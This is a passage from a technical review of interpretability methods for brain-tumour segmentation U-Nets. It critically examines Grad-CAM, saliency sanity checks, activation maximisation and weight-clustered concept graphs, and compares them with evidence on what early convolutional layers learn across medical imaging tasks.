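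The threshold can also fail completely when a filter rarely activates. A strict corner detector with a ReLU, for example, might output zero at more than 99% of positions. The top 1% threshold is then zero, so keeping every pixel at or above it keeps the entire image. Keeping only pixels above the threshold avoids this.

Enlarging the map also adds error at deeper levels. At the third encoder level, each grid position covers a block of 4×4 image pixels, so one active position becomes a blurred patch, and two nearby corners can merge. First-level maps already have the resolution of the image and do not need enlarging. For early filters, researchers would therefore get the best comparison by scoring the raw first-level maps, without cleaning them, against computed edges with a stated tolerance.

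### Grad-CAM for a segmentation network

Concept masks ignore the network's output. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) weights each feature map by its effect on a predicted class. It was designed for classifiers, which give a single score per class, so Natekar and colleagues average the output map for class c over its P pixels. With S for the output map and A for the feature map of filter k in the chosen layer, which has N positions, the calculation is:

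```
y(c)     =  (1/P) × sum of S(c) over all output pixels
β(k, c)  =  (1/N) × sum of ∂y(c)/∂A(k) over all positions
heatmap  =  ReLU( sum over k of β(k, c) × A(k) )
```

The first line turns the segmentation into one number, such as the average oedema score. The second calculates a weight for each filter, which is how much that number rises, on average, when the filter's response rises slightly at one position. The third multiplies the feature maps by these weights, adds them up, and sets negative totals to zero. Natekar and colleagues applied this to every layer to see how the highlighted area changes with depth. The 2020 concept-graph study uses a related heatmap for groups of filters.

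For a single filter, Grad-CAM adds no information about location to the filter's own feature map, A. The sum has one term, β × A, and A has no negative values if it has passed through a ReLU. The heatmap is therefore A scaled by β when β is positive, and blank when β is negative, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. A filter that responds to healthy tissue can help the network find the tumour through a negative weight, but Grad-CAM for the tumour class would not show where that filter responds.

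Averaging can also make an edge filter look unimportant. A stronger edge may raise the tumour score on one side of the border and lower it on the other. Since y averages over both sides, the two effects can cancel, leaving β close to zero even though the network uses the filter to place the border.

*Explainable hybrid vision transformers and convolutional network for multimodal glioma segmentation* presents Grad-CAM maps for individual filters of another brain-tumour network and again finds an unlabelled white-and-grey-matter concept, this time in the first encoder block. This makes it more likely that such filters recur across networks, but it does not show whether they respond to anatomy or to brightness, because the concept was again named by looking at the map.

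### Heatmaps that resemble edge detectors

Grad-CAM is one of many saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some of the heatmaps these methods produce closely resemble the output of an ordinary edge detector, which is not trained and does not use the network. They designed two tests to determine which methods depend on what the network has learned.

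The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. The heatmap should change a great deal, since this erases what the network learned. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The tests covered Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and small networks for pictures of digits and clothing.

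| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much the class score changes when each pixel changes | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps from the last convolutional layer | Passed |
| Guided Backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Failed |
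| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The gradient, or an average of gradients, multiplied by the image | Mixed |

Guided Backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one. Mixed results are harder to notice by eye. One method multiplies its output by the image, so the outline of a photographed bird stayed visible in the heatmap even after several blocks of the network had random weights. But the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original heatmap.

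Adebayo and colleagues explain why gradient maps resemble edges using a network with one 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. The gradient is constant in flat areas, where the ReLU is in the same state everywhere, and changes at edges, where the ReLU is active at only some positions.

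On a vertical border that is dark on the left, the filter V gives a positive output only in the two columns of pixels next to the border. If a zero output counts as inactive, the gradient across the border is 0, −3, −3, 3, 3, 0, so the heatmap shows a band four pixels wide along the edge. A random filter usually produces a band too, but with different gradient values. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle holds for deeper networks.

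*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, concludes that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM are essentially edge detectors. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives reason to qualify this conclusion. Most images in the original 2018 tests contain one main object, so a trained and a random network may both highlight it. The 2021 study put two objects, such as a digit and a shape, in each image and trained separate networks to name one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed this modified test, highlighting the object that determined the label and producing maps that looked different from those of a random network. The outcome therefore depends on the images as well as the method. The 2018 failures still show that a plausible heatmap can come from a network that has learned nothing, so a control is necessary.

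The problem is especially awkward for research on edge detectors, because the artefact looks exactly like what researchers hope to find. Grad-CAM passed the test, but this offers limited reassurance because Adebayo and colleagues computed it at the last convolutional layer of classifiers, whereas a study of low-level concepts applies it to the first layers of a segmentation network. Feature maps in those layers follow the edges of the image quite closely, and even random filters would produce some maps of this kind.

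An untrained U-Net of the same design would be a useful control. Random filters can also respond to edges, so its first-level heatmaps may show the same borders as the trained network's. If they do, the trained network's early filters may still detect edges, but the heatmaps would not be evidence that training produced these detectors or that the network uses them to find a tumour.

### Activation maximisation

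Activation maximisation builds an image that excites a filter, rather than searching existing images for pixels that do. It starts from a random image and changes the pixels step by step to increase the filter's response. For a first-layer filter with weights w, applied at one position, the best input x can be calculated directly. Maximising w·x − λ‖x‖², where the second term penalises large pixel values, gives x = w/(2λ), which is a rescaled copy of the filter's weights. The method becomes informative for deeper filters, whose responses depend on many layers of weights.

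In a brain-tumour network the result has four channels, one for each MRI scan. Natekar and colleagues found that without further constraints the method produced extreme pixel values and repeating patterns full of fine noise. Repetition is unsurprising if the target is the response of the whole feature map, because an edge filter responds more in total to many stripes than to a single border. They therefore added regularisers, terms that favour images with certain properties:

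x* = argmax [ F(x) − ζ·TV(x) − γ·D(x, s) − λ‖x‖² ]

F is the filter's response. TV, for total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. D measures how far the image is from a template s, the average of the input images. (The paper has a plus sign before the third term, but Natekar and colleagues describe minimising this distance, so the formula here has a minus.) The coefficients were about 10⁻⁵ for ζ, 10⁻² for γ and 10⁻⁴ for λ. Natekar and colleagues also shifted the image by about 8 pixels and rotated it by about 10 degrees during the search, so that only patterns that tolerate small movements remained. The shifts reduced the noise more than any other measure, and even shifts of 2 or 3 pixels made shapes clearer.

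These constraints affect edges and keypoints differently. Along a row that rises from dark to bright, total variation is the same whether the rise takes one pixel or ten, so penalizing it removes ripples but leaves sharp edges intact. The penalty is higher for small spots, because at a contrast of 1, an isolated bright pixel adds 4 to the total, while a straight vertical edge adds 1 per pixel of length. A penalty strong enough to matter therefore works against the image that a spot detector responds to most strongly.

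The template introduces a different bias. Natekar and colleagues report that strengthening the template term pulls the image towards a brain-like ellipse. A curved border in the finished image may therefore come from the template rather than the filter.

La Rosa and colleagues concede that it is "still not clear" whether the pictures faithfully reflect what a filter detects. They add that the search is partly random, so two runs for the same filter can give different pictures, and that each picture captures few of the patterns that activate the filter. They suggest that radiologists should help to choose the regularisers. Medical judgement might make the pictures easier to read, but it could not by itself make them more faithful. A more direct test of faithfulness would be to compare the filter's response to the picture with its response to a drawn edge or corner.

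### Filters that respond to several concepts

All three methods tend to give a filter one description, based on its strongest responses. Later work on image classifiers suggests that this is often too simple. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection by replacing the single label with a logical formula, such as "street AND NOT building". Their method, Compositional Explanations, builds the formula term by term, keeping only the best few candidates at each step. A longer formula can raise the IoU without explaining the filter any better, because each added OR makes the formula cover more pixels. They found that 31% of units responded most strongly to unrelated concepts.

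La Rosa and colleagues extended this to weaker responses. They divided each unit's non-zero responses into five ranges and searched for the three-concept formula that best matched each range. This search is slow, so they quickly estimated the highest IoU each formula could reach, which let them skip most candidates. For the standard top range, this reduced the number of formulas to check from about 40,000 to 129 per unit. They tested units in the last layer of ResNet18, another classifier, on photographs of scenes.

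| Range of responses | Average IoU | Units with only a default label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

Default labels are broad formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues found the same kind of label in every range when they analysed untrained networks, so they treat these labels as a sign that the unit does not respond to anything specific. The weakest responses had by far the highest IoU and almost always had a default label. A label can therefore have a high IoU because it covers most of every image, and choosing a range by IoU alone would favour the least informative one.

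Above the weakest ranges, some units became steadily more specific as their response grew. One, for example, responded to streets in increasingly particular settings. But another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Counting all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts. They warn that this judgement is subjective, and it also depends on how the ranges are divided. The 85% figure probably overstates how many units combine several real concepts, because it includes the weak responses that their own analysis found mostly meaningless.

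For edge filters in a medical network, the ranges would have a different meaning, because response strength depends on both contrast and direction. V gives 3 both on a vertical edge with a contrast of 1 and on a diagonal edge with a contrast of 1.5. In a scan with the skull removed, the step from empty background to brain tissue can be stronger than the step from oedema to healthy tissue. The top 1% of an edge filter's responses might then lie mostly along the rim of the brain, with the tumour border appearing only in a lower range. The concept mask would make the filter look like a brain-outline detector, even if it also responds to every tumour border with the right direction.

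## Edge and keypoint groups found in a brain-tumour U-Net

One layer of a U-Net can contain dozens of filters with nearly the same weights, so naming them one at a time produces many repeats. Kori, Natekar and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks for Medical Imaging using Concept Graphs*, assumed that filters with similar weights detect the same concept, so they grouped these filters and gave each group one name. They wanted a graph of concepts that a doctor could follow from the scan to the predicted tumour. They named two groups in layer 3 after edges and one group in layer 5 after keypoints.

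Their network is a U-Net with residual connections, trained on BraTS. On 48 held-out scans, it reached Dice scores of 0.788 for whole tumour, 0.743 for tumour core and 0.649 for enhancing tumour. The whole-tumour score matches the 0.79 that Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi reported for the ResNet version in their filter-by-filter study, so the two papers may describe the same network. Kori and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. They first posted the work in August 2020 as *Abstracting Deep Neural Networks into Concept Graphs for Concept Level Interpretability*, and Natekar lists it under that title as accepted at a 2021 workshop on health intelligence.

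### Grouping filters by their weights

A 3×3 filter that reads c feature maps has c grids of nine weights, one grid per map. Kori and colleagues average these grids into a single one:

w_rep = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_c) / c

This leaves nine numbers per filter, however many maps the filter reads. (Their text describes an average over output channels, but their formula divides by the number of input channels. Averaging over outputs would merge the filters themselves and leave nothing to group.)

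They then add position information to "amplify the difference between symmetric weights", such as those of an edge filter and its mirror image. They give no formula for this step, and its effect depends on how they did it. Appending row and column numbers to the weights would not change the distances between filters, because every filter would have the same numbers and they would cancel in the subtraction. Multiplying each weight by a factor that depends on its position would change the distances, because some positions would count more than others.

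The last step is hierarchical clustering by Euclidean distance. Each filter starts in its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the closest remaining pair is farther apart than a chosen threshold, so the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. BioExp, the study's open-source code, uses a threshold of 0.5 for every layer. Kori and colleagues do not state how they measure the distance between two groups, which can affect the result. The software library scikit-learn, for example, offers both the largest and the smallest distance between members of the two groups. With the smallest distance, two very different filters can end up in the same group if a chain of intermediate filters links them.

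Euclidean distance depends on the size of the weights as well as their pattern. The Prewitt filters V and H are 3.5 apart. If both are scaled to a tenth of their size, the distance between them falls to 0.35, while the small V is 2.2 away from the full-sized V. A group could therefore consist of weak filters that detect edges in different directions, with the strong filters for each direction in other groups. Averaging over maps also makes the values in the grids smaller. If the weights are unrelated, an average over 256 maps has a quarter of the spread of an average over 16. Unless the code rescales the grids first, a single threshold will merge filters more readily in the deeper layers, which read more maps.

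### Turning a group into a heatmap

To find out what a group responds to, Kori and colleagues cut the network off after the group's layer, l, and set the weights of all other filters in that layer to zero. An extra 1×1 convolution then combines the remaining feature maps into one. With A(m) for feature map m in the layer before, l − 1, the calculation has three steps:

```
y     =  average over all positions of the group's mean response in layer l
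β(m)  =  average over all positions of ∂y/∂A(m)
map   =  ReLU( sum over m of β(m) × A(m) )
```

They call the result a concept attention map. It has the same form as Grad-CAM, but y is the group's average response instead of the score for a tumour class. The map therefore cannot show whether the network uses the group to find tumours. It is also made only of feature maps from the layer before the group, each multiplied by one number.

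BioExp silences a filter by setting both its weights and its added constant to zero, because the constant alone could still produce the same positive value at every pixel. However, the graph module in the released code silences the group under study and keeps the others, which is the reverse of the published procedure. The code is therefore an imperfect guide to how the published maps were made.

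Kori and colleagues laid each map over the patient's FLAIR scan and described what they saw, using anatomical terms from a brain atlas. They report no independent raters or overlap score such as IoU.

### The twelve published groups

| Layer | Group | Description by Kori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | No region of the input |
| 3 | 1 | Concave edges |
| 3 | 2 | Linear edges |
| 5 | 2 | Interior keypoints |
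| 13 | 0 | Lateral boundary of the left hemisphere |
| 13 | 3 | Lateral boundary of the left hemisphere and tumour core boundary |
| 15 | 2 | Anterior tumour boundary |
| 15 | 3 | Tumour core boundary |
| 17 | 0 | Lateral brain boundary and tumour core boundary |
| 19 | 2 | Whole tumour boundary |
| 21 | 1 | Diffuse tumour core region |
| 21 | 2 | Tumour core region |

The catalogue shows only some of the groups. If the groups in each layer are numbered from zero without gaps, these seven layers have at least 21 groups, and the catalogue shows 12 of them. Layer 5 has at least three groups, but only the keypoint group appears, so readers cannot tell how typical keypoints are of that layer or whether its other groups had recognisable content.

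The catalogue also has a gap between layers 5 and 13, so it does not show edges turning into tumour boundaries step by step. In a plain U-Net, the gap would contain the rest of the encoder and the bottleneck, and layers 13 to 21 would all belong to the decoder. The catalogue would then go straight from edges and keypoints near the input to boundaries in layers that already receive copied encoder maps through skip connections.

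Some of the anatomical names may also describe low-level concepts. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so its response doesn't depend directly on which hemisphere it is applied to. But a skull-stripped brain lies on a dark background, so from left to right, brightness rises at one side of the brain and falls at the other. A filter like V, followed by a ReLU, would respond strongly along only one side. A group called "lateral boundary of the left hemisphere" could therefore be detecting edges of one polarity.

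### Silhouette scores

Kori and colleagues measure the quality of their groups with the silhouette score, which compares each filter's distance to its own group with its distance to the next nearest group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is the filter's average distance to the other members of its group, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is near 1 for a filter deep inside a compact group, 0 for one on the border between two groups, and negative for one closer to another group than to its own.

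The mean silhouette score for the tumour network was 0.241, which Kori and colleagues describe as "weak but significant clusters". A filter with this score is 24% closer, on average, to its own group than to the next one. The paper reports no significance test, and the score alone cannot show that distinct groups exist. Cutting a line of evenly spread numbers in half gives a mean silhouette of about 0.63, and cutting a round, nine-dimensional cloud of random points in half gives about 0.07, though neither contains distinct groups. The score expected by chance so depends heavily on how the weights vary, and a useful baseline would be the same clustering applied to random weights with a similar spread.

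For comparison, *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) grouped activations from a network that analyses cells in tissue images. The mean silhouette score fell from 0.355 with 4 groups to 0.191 with 512, which the study treats as declining quality. The tumour network's score of 0.241 is nearer the bottom of that range, though scores for activations and weights are only loosely comparable.

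The way the groups were chosen may also have raised the score. In their slides, Kori and colleagues use the silhouette to find the best number of groups in each layer. If they did the same for the published groups, the 0.241 is an average of scores selected for being high. It also covers all the weights they analysed, so the groups in layers 3 and 5 could be tighter or looser than the average.

### Stability and resampling

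In the first of two further tests on the heatmaps, Kori and colleagues computed the map of one group for several patients and found that it marked similar structures each time, wherever the tumour was. They show this for the whole-tumour boundary in layer 19 and the tumour core in layer 21. This consistency is meaningful because tumours vary in position and shape. It would be weaker evidence for an early group that follows the outline of the brain, since the BraTS organisers aligned all the scans to a common template.

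The second test replaces the group's weights with random ones. Kori and colleagues calculated the mean and spread of the group's weights at each position in the filter. They then drew new weights from a Gaussian with that mean and spread and recomputed the map with these weights in the network. As controls, they drew weights from a Gaussian fitted to the whole layer and from a uniform distribution over the group's weights.

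| Source of the new weights | Resulting maps |
|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to the group, position by position | Similar to the original in every run |
| Gaussian fitted to all weights in the layer | Different region, varying from run to run |
| Uniform distribution over the group's weights | Different region, varying from run to run |

They conclude that a group's weights come from one underlying distribution and that a Gaussian describes it reasonably well. For the tumour network, they show this test only in layer 19. Their formula for the spread also contains a mistake: it averages the differences from the mean, which always gives zero, so every new filter would be identical to the group's average. They presumably used the standard deviation instead.

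The controls rule out the possibility that any weights of about the right size would give the same map. They don't show whether the map depends on the pattern of the weights, which is what makes a filter an edge detector, or only on their average.

### Averaging can cancel an edge filter

Three calculations help show how far the names in layers 3 and 5 can be trusted. None comes from Kori and colleagues, but each applies their published steps to simple filters. The first concerns the average over input channels.

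Suppose a filter applies V to one input map and −V to another, and has zero weights for the rest. It detects edges, because it responds where the first map has a stronger vertical edge than the second. But its average grid is (V − V)/c, which is nine zeros, so the clustering step treats it the same as a filter whose weights are all zero and which never responds to anything.

Such filters are plausible in early layers, where a filter may well give weights of opposite sign to the separate maps for the two edge polarities. Filters that respond to different borders can also land in the same group. If one filter applies V to a map of bright tissue and another applies V to a map of dark fluid, both have the average V/c.

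Averaging also dilutes the pattern of a filter that relies on a single map. For example, a filter in a layer with 64 input maps might apply V to one map and have random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the rest. In the average grid, the edge pattern contributes weights of 1/64, or about 0.016, while the random weights add noise of about 0.012, nearly as large as the pattern.

The slides suggest that Kori and colleagues may not always have averaged the weights. They show the "unrolled" weights of 64 filters from an early U-Net layer, each a 3×3×16 block, next to the filters' silhouette plot. If the clustering used all 144 numbers per filter, opposite edge filters would not cancel. The corresponding figure in the paper attributes the weights to the retina classifier instead, so it is unclear from that figure whether averaged or unrolled weights produced the tumour catalogue.

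### The heatmap may show the layer before

The second calculation concerns the number β(m) that multiplies each earlier feature map. Take a single convolution followed by a ReLU, and ignore the borders of the image. A small change in A(m) at one position reaches the filter's output at nine positions, each time through a different weight, and only where the ReLU is active. Adding this up over the whole image counts each of the nine weights once for every active position. Up to a constant factor, the result is:

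β(m) = average over the group's filters of a × s(m)

Here, a is the share of positions where the filter is active, and s(m) is the sum of its nine weights for map m. The arrangement of those weights affects the result only through a.

For an edge filter like V, s(m) is zero, so the concept attention map is blank for every image, however strongly the filter responds to edges. Group 0 in layer 3, which matched no region, could consist of filters that never respond, but it could equally contain the cleanest edge detectors in the layer.

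An edge filter whose weights sum to a small remainder, such as 0.2, gives a faint copy of the earlier feature map, which won't look faint if the software stretches heatmaps to full brightness. The heatmap shows whatever the earlier map contains, whether edges or plain bright tissue. In a mixed group, filters that respond broadly also outweigh the edge filters. For example, an edge filter with a remainder of 0.2 that is active at 5% of positions contributes 0.01 to β(m), while a filter whose weights sum to 1 and which is active at 40% of positions contributes 0.4.

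Keypoints have the same problem. The two-layer corner unit described earlier can fire only at the corner. Its grids for the V map and the H map each sum to 1, so its concept attention map is proportional to the V map plus the H map. On the corner image, this gives 4 at the corner and 3 along both borders. The heatmap would therefore show two long edges, slightly brighter where they meet. If the unit also subtracted V one pixel above and H one pixel to the left, to ignore strong straight edges, both grids would sum to zero and the map would be blank.

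The isolated bright points in the layer 5 map mean that some weighted mixture of the previous layer's feature maps must peak there, but they do not show that the filters in the keypoint group respond at those points.

The calculation is exact only for a single convolution. A ReLU between the earlier map and the filter blocks some of the gradient, which makes the cancellation for V incomplete. A residual connection that adds the earlier map to the output would also change β(m). Max pooling does not change the total because it passes each gradient to exactly one pixel. The formula therefore describes a strong tendency in the real network, and some published maps may depend more on the arrangement of the weights than the formula implies.

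It also explains why the resampling test could succeed without any edge detection. Weights drawn from a distribution with the same mean at every position have the same sum on average. As long as the filters stay active at about the same share of positions, β(m) hardly changes and the map looks the same. Weights drawn from the whole layer have different sums and give a different map. A stricter control would shuffle the nine weights within each grid, which destroys an edge filter but leaves its sum unchanged. If the map stayed the same after the shuffle, it would depend little on edges detected by that filter.

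The problem is minor for the broad claim that early layers carry edge information, since the layer before an early layer is also early. It matters much more for the claim that a particular group detects concave edges. A simple remedy is to plot the group's own feature maps, which the method already computes to obtain y.

### Whether "concave" means curved

A filter can respond only to a bend inside its receptive field, so the third calculation starts from the size of that field at layer 3, which Kori and colleagues do not state. In a plain U-Net, the receptive field is 10 pixels wide at the third convolution and 24 pixels wide at the fifth.

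Their residual connections make the count less certain. The examples on PyPI's *BioExp* page use automatic layer names such as "conv2d_3", which number every convolution in the network. Residual blocks often contain extra 1×1 convolutions on the shortcut to adjust the number of maps. These would be numbered too but wouldn't widen the receptive field, so layer 3 could still be in the first level, with a field of 5 pixels or less. A larger filter at the start of the network would make the field larger. Ten pixels is the most natural estimate, but it isn't established.

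In a horizontal slice, a human brain is roughly 140 mm wide, so its outline has a radius of about 70 pixels. An arc of radius R departs from a straight line over a stretch of length L by:

d = R − √(R² − L²/4)

| Width of the field | Brain outline, radius 70 | Tumour outline, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 0.04 pixels | 0.16 pixels |
| 10 pixels | 0.18 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 24 pixels | 1.0 pixels | 4.0 pixels |

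The brain's outline is practically straight over 10 pixels. A unit with a receptive field that wide might just detect the curve of a small tumour, but noise and blur would mostly hide the curve of the brain. Kori and colleagues say the early groups correspond to "edges in a specific direction or brain boundaries", which suggests that much of the highlighted area lies along the brain's outline.

An ordinary edge filter can produce a curved highlight there. V still gives two-thirds of its full response on an edge tilted by 45 degrees. On a circle of radius 70, the part of the outline within 45 degrees of vertical on one side is about 110 pixels long and bulges by 20 pixels. This arc is obvious in the whole slice, but the edge within the filter's field is nearly straight at every position along it. The same is true if the highlighted edges come from the previous layer, where the fields are smaller.

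"Concave edges" may therefore describe the shape of the highlighted region rather than the pattern that the filters detect. The two edge groups in layer 3 might respond most strongly to edges in different directions, with one highlighting a rounder part of the brain's outline and the other a flatter part. To test this, researchers could draw straight and curved edges with the same direction at the centre and compare the filters' responses, as the Distill group did for its curve detectors. If the filters responded equally to both, "edges in one direction" would be a better name.

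### Replication and later use

Kori and colleagues gave similar names to some groups near the input of the study's retina classifier, which was trained on photographs. In its first layer, one group matched no region and another was named "right lateral edges". The next layer they show also has a group named after lateral edges. But the same people named the groups in both networks by eye, using the same kind of heatmap, so any bias in the method would affect both.

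As of October 2026, no independent study appears to have repeated the weight clustering on another brain-tumour U-Net. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* covers 75 studies and lists only two that analyse weights in segmentation networks, the clustering study and the earlier filter-by-filter study, which share three authors. The review repeats the account that the network detects edges in its lower layers and the tumour in its upper ones, but adds no new evidence for the edge groups.

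The software seems to have had few outside users. Ecosyste.ms' *bioexp* page lists 30 stars and five forks, and all seven recorded issues came from Kori's own account. The code was last changed in March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Explainability of Deep Learning Models* entry. The package requires TensorFlow 1.14, released in 2019, which makes it harder to run today.

BioExp includes a test that could have strengthened the original study. It can silence a group of filters and measure how far the Dice score falls for each tumour region, then compare this with silencing an equal number of filters chosen at random from the rest of the layer, repeated ten times by default. If silencing the edge group harmed the tumour outline more than silencing random filters did, that would be evidence that the network depends on the group, whether or not "edge" is the right label for it. Kori and colleagues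 report no results from this test. It uses a single image by default, so anyone who runs it would need to raise that number first.

Later work on the same task has mostly used other methods. *Demystifying Deep Learning-based Brain Tumor Segmentation with 3D UNets and Explainable AI* (2025) compares a plain U-Net, a residual U-Net and an attention U-Net, and explains them with Grad-CAM and attention maps. These methods highlight regions of the scan but do not sort filters into groups, so the results neither confirm nor contradict the catalogue.

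*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) uses the most similar method. It also builds a graph of concepts across layers, but it groups image regions by the activations they produce. It divides each image into regions of similar activation at a given layer, clusters the regions from many images, and then estimates how much each concept contributes to concepts in deeper layers. Because the method never averages filter weights, opposite edge filters cannot cancel. However, the groups depend on the chosen images, which Kori and colleagues wanted to avoid. The paper demonstrates the method on object recognition and suggests that it could extend to segmentation.

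## What early layers learn across organs and imaging methods

The 2020 catalogue of edge and keypoint groups describes one brain-tumour network, and its heatmaps may partly show the layer before each group. Other researchers have studied early layers without those heatmaps, in networks for cells, skin, lungs, hearts and breasts. Most found edges, but they also found blobs, slow gradients and noise, and they rarely counted how common each pattern was. Their work is therefore good evidence that early layers contain edge detectors, but weaker evidence that edges dominate.

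### Early feature maps

*Analysis of the performance of U-Net neural networks* (Françani, 2019) examined feature maps from a U-Net that segments yeast cells in microscope images. Tiny structures called traps hold the cells in place on a chip. The first layers responded along the borders of cells and traps, and deeper layers responded to whole objects. These maps are the filters' own outputs, so they can't be showing the previous layer. But in ordinary transmitted light, a yeast cell is visible mainly by its rim, so an untrained network might well produce similar maps.

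The Segmentation Ability Map scores each layer of a network. At every pixel, a layer with 64 feature maps gives a list of 64 numbers. He et al. average these lists over the pixels that the network's final output labels as the target, and separately over the remaining pixels. They then assign each pixel to the group whose average is closer to that pixel's list, and compute the Dice score between the resulting target region and the expert's outline. They applied this method to 18 layers of U-Nets trained to segment brain tumours, skin lesions, COVID-19 lung infections, the prostate and the pancreas.

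The score generally rose from the early layers to the late ones, with a dip in the middle, where the maps are coarse. He and colleagues plotted the early-layer scores but tabulated exact scores only for the last layer, which reached 0.79 for brain tumours, 0.83 for skin lesions and 0.34 for the pancreas. They describe the early maps as containing texture, boundaries and spatial structure, along with image noise.

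An early layer can detect edges very well and still score low because, as with concept masks, a filter that marks only a tumour's border overlaps poorly with the filled tumour. A filter that responded imprecisely to the whole tumour could easily score higher.

He and colleagues also retrained the U-Nets with an added reward for hidden layers that separate the target. The hidden layers' scores rose, but the final outlines hardly changed (for brain tumours, the Dice score was 0.843 with the reward and 0.847 without it). A U-Net can therefore reach nearly the same result with somewhat different hidden features, and edge maps near the input may be one of several workable solutions.

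Feature maps from early layers also seem to look alike. Zheng, Miao and Sankaran (2021), in *Interactive Visualization and Representation Analysis Applied to Glacier Segmentation*, trained a U-Net to find glaciers in satellite images and plotted eight randomly chosen maps from each of several layers. The first-layer maps captured basic features and resembled one another, while the bottleneck maps varied. This fits the assumption behind the 2020 catalogue that many filters in a layer do nearly the same job, though eight maps per layer from one image are a small sample.

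Early layers also settle quickly during training. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) tracked how much information each of 23 layers shared with the output, a quantity called mutual information and measured in bits. The first two layers reached their maximum of about 3 bits within a few passes through the training data. Layers 8 to 14, at the bottom of the network, were still changing after 6,000 passes and never reached 3 bits.

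High information about the output in the first two layers could come from edge detectors that form quickly, or from layers that had little to learn. Even a first layer that only copied the image would keep all of the image's information about the output, and no later layer can add to that.

### Filter weights

Some of the oldest evidence comes from the first-layer filters of networks that detect or classify structures in CT scans rather than outline them. *Improving Computer-aided Detection using Convolutional Neural Networks and Random View Aggregation* (2015) shows 64 of these filters for each of three tasks. The filters for bone metastases were mainly complex gradients, blobs and differences of Gaussians, which subtract a broad blur from a narrow one and so respond to spots. Those for lymph nodes were mostly blobs and gradients in various directions. In *Anatomy-specific classification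 of medical images using deep convolutional nets* (2015), the first-layer filters of a CT classifier captured low spatial frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness rather than sharp borders.

Blobs and spots are closer to keypoints than to edges, and a filter for gradual changes would respond only weakly to fine detail. So edges were not clearly the main pattern in these early networks, and the mix of patterns depended on the target. A lymph node on CT is roughly round, for example, so a blob filter is a reasonable first step in finding one.

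Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) compared filters from many networks in *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?* They treated each 3×3 grid of weights separately, so a filter that reads 64 maps contributes 64 grids. They described every grid as a mixture of the same basic patterns and compared how the amounts of each pattern were distributed in different networks. In an earlier study of hundreds of networks, medical ones had stood out because certain amounts occurred disproportionately often.

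The cause was CompNet, a family of networks that separate the brain from the rest of the head on MRI. Some of its layers had learned grids with only two distinct values. U-Nets for lungs on CT and for brains on MRI had similar distributions, and medical U-Nets differed only slightly from one trained to segment cars. A U-Net trained on seismic data was very different. Among the chest X-ray classifiers, the clearest outlier was trained on a pneumonia dataset, although its images were the same kind as the others'. The choice of dataset can therefore matter more than whether the images are medical.

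Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that medical networks don't learn fundamentally different filters than other networks do, so pre-training on any diverse images should help them. This fits the idea that early layers learn the same general patterns everywhere, but it is weak evidence because the comparison pools filters from all layers, and very few of those come from early layers. In the original U-Net with four MRI scans as input, the first encoder level has 4,352 of about 3.1 million 3×3 grids of weights, or 0.14%. First-level filters could therefore differ completely between two networks without visibly changing the pooled result.

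The similarity of trained filters also leaves open how much of their structure has to come from training. One could test this by giving the first layer random weights, freezing them, and training only the rest of the network. Linear algebra suggests that the network would lose less than one might expect. A 3×3 grid has nine weights, so the next layer can almost always build any other grid, including the Prewitt filters V and H, as a weighted sum of nine random grids. With four input channels, a filter has 36 weights, and 64 random filters are still more than enough.

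The ReLU between the two layers complicates this because it removes negative responses before the addition. A pair of filters with opposite signs would solve the problem, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Random filters don't come in exact pairs, so the next layer could only approximate an edge filter. But a random grid is already partly an edge filter, because V and H account for two-ninths of its squared weights on average. If a U-Net with a frozen random first layer still drew good outlines, it could well be detecting edges one layer later. The result would mean only that training doesn't have to put edge detectors in the first layer.

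### Early layers and new scanners

Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues (2020), in *First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones*, tested the theory that edges are the same in all images, which is why engineers adapting a network to new images often freeze the first layers and retrain the last. The task was to outline the brain in 359 MRI scans of the head. The scans came from Siemens, GE and Philips machines, with field strengths of 1.5 and 3 tesla for each manufacturer.

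The surface Dice scores here count points on the predicted and expert borders as matching if they are within 1 mm of each other. U-Nets tested on the type of scanner they were trained on scored between 0.85 and 0.89. The average was 0.56 across the 30 combinations in which the training and test scanners differed.

| Trained on | Tested on | Surface Dice | Score of a network trained on the test scanner |
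|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, 3 T | GE, 1.5 T | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| GE, 1.5 T | Siemens, 3 T | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Philips, 1.5 T | GE, 1.5 T | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| GE, 1.5 T | Philips, 1.5 T | 0.87 | 0.89 |

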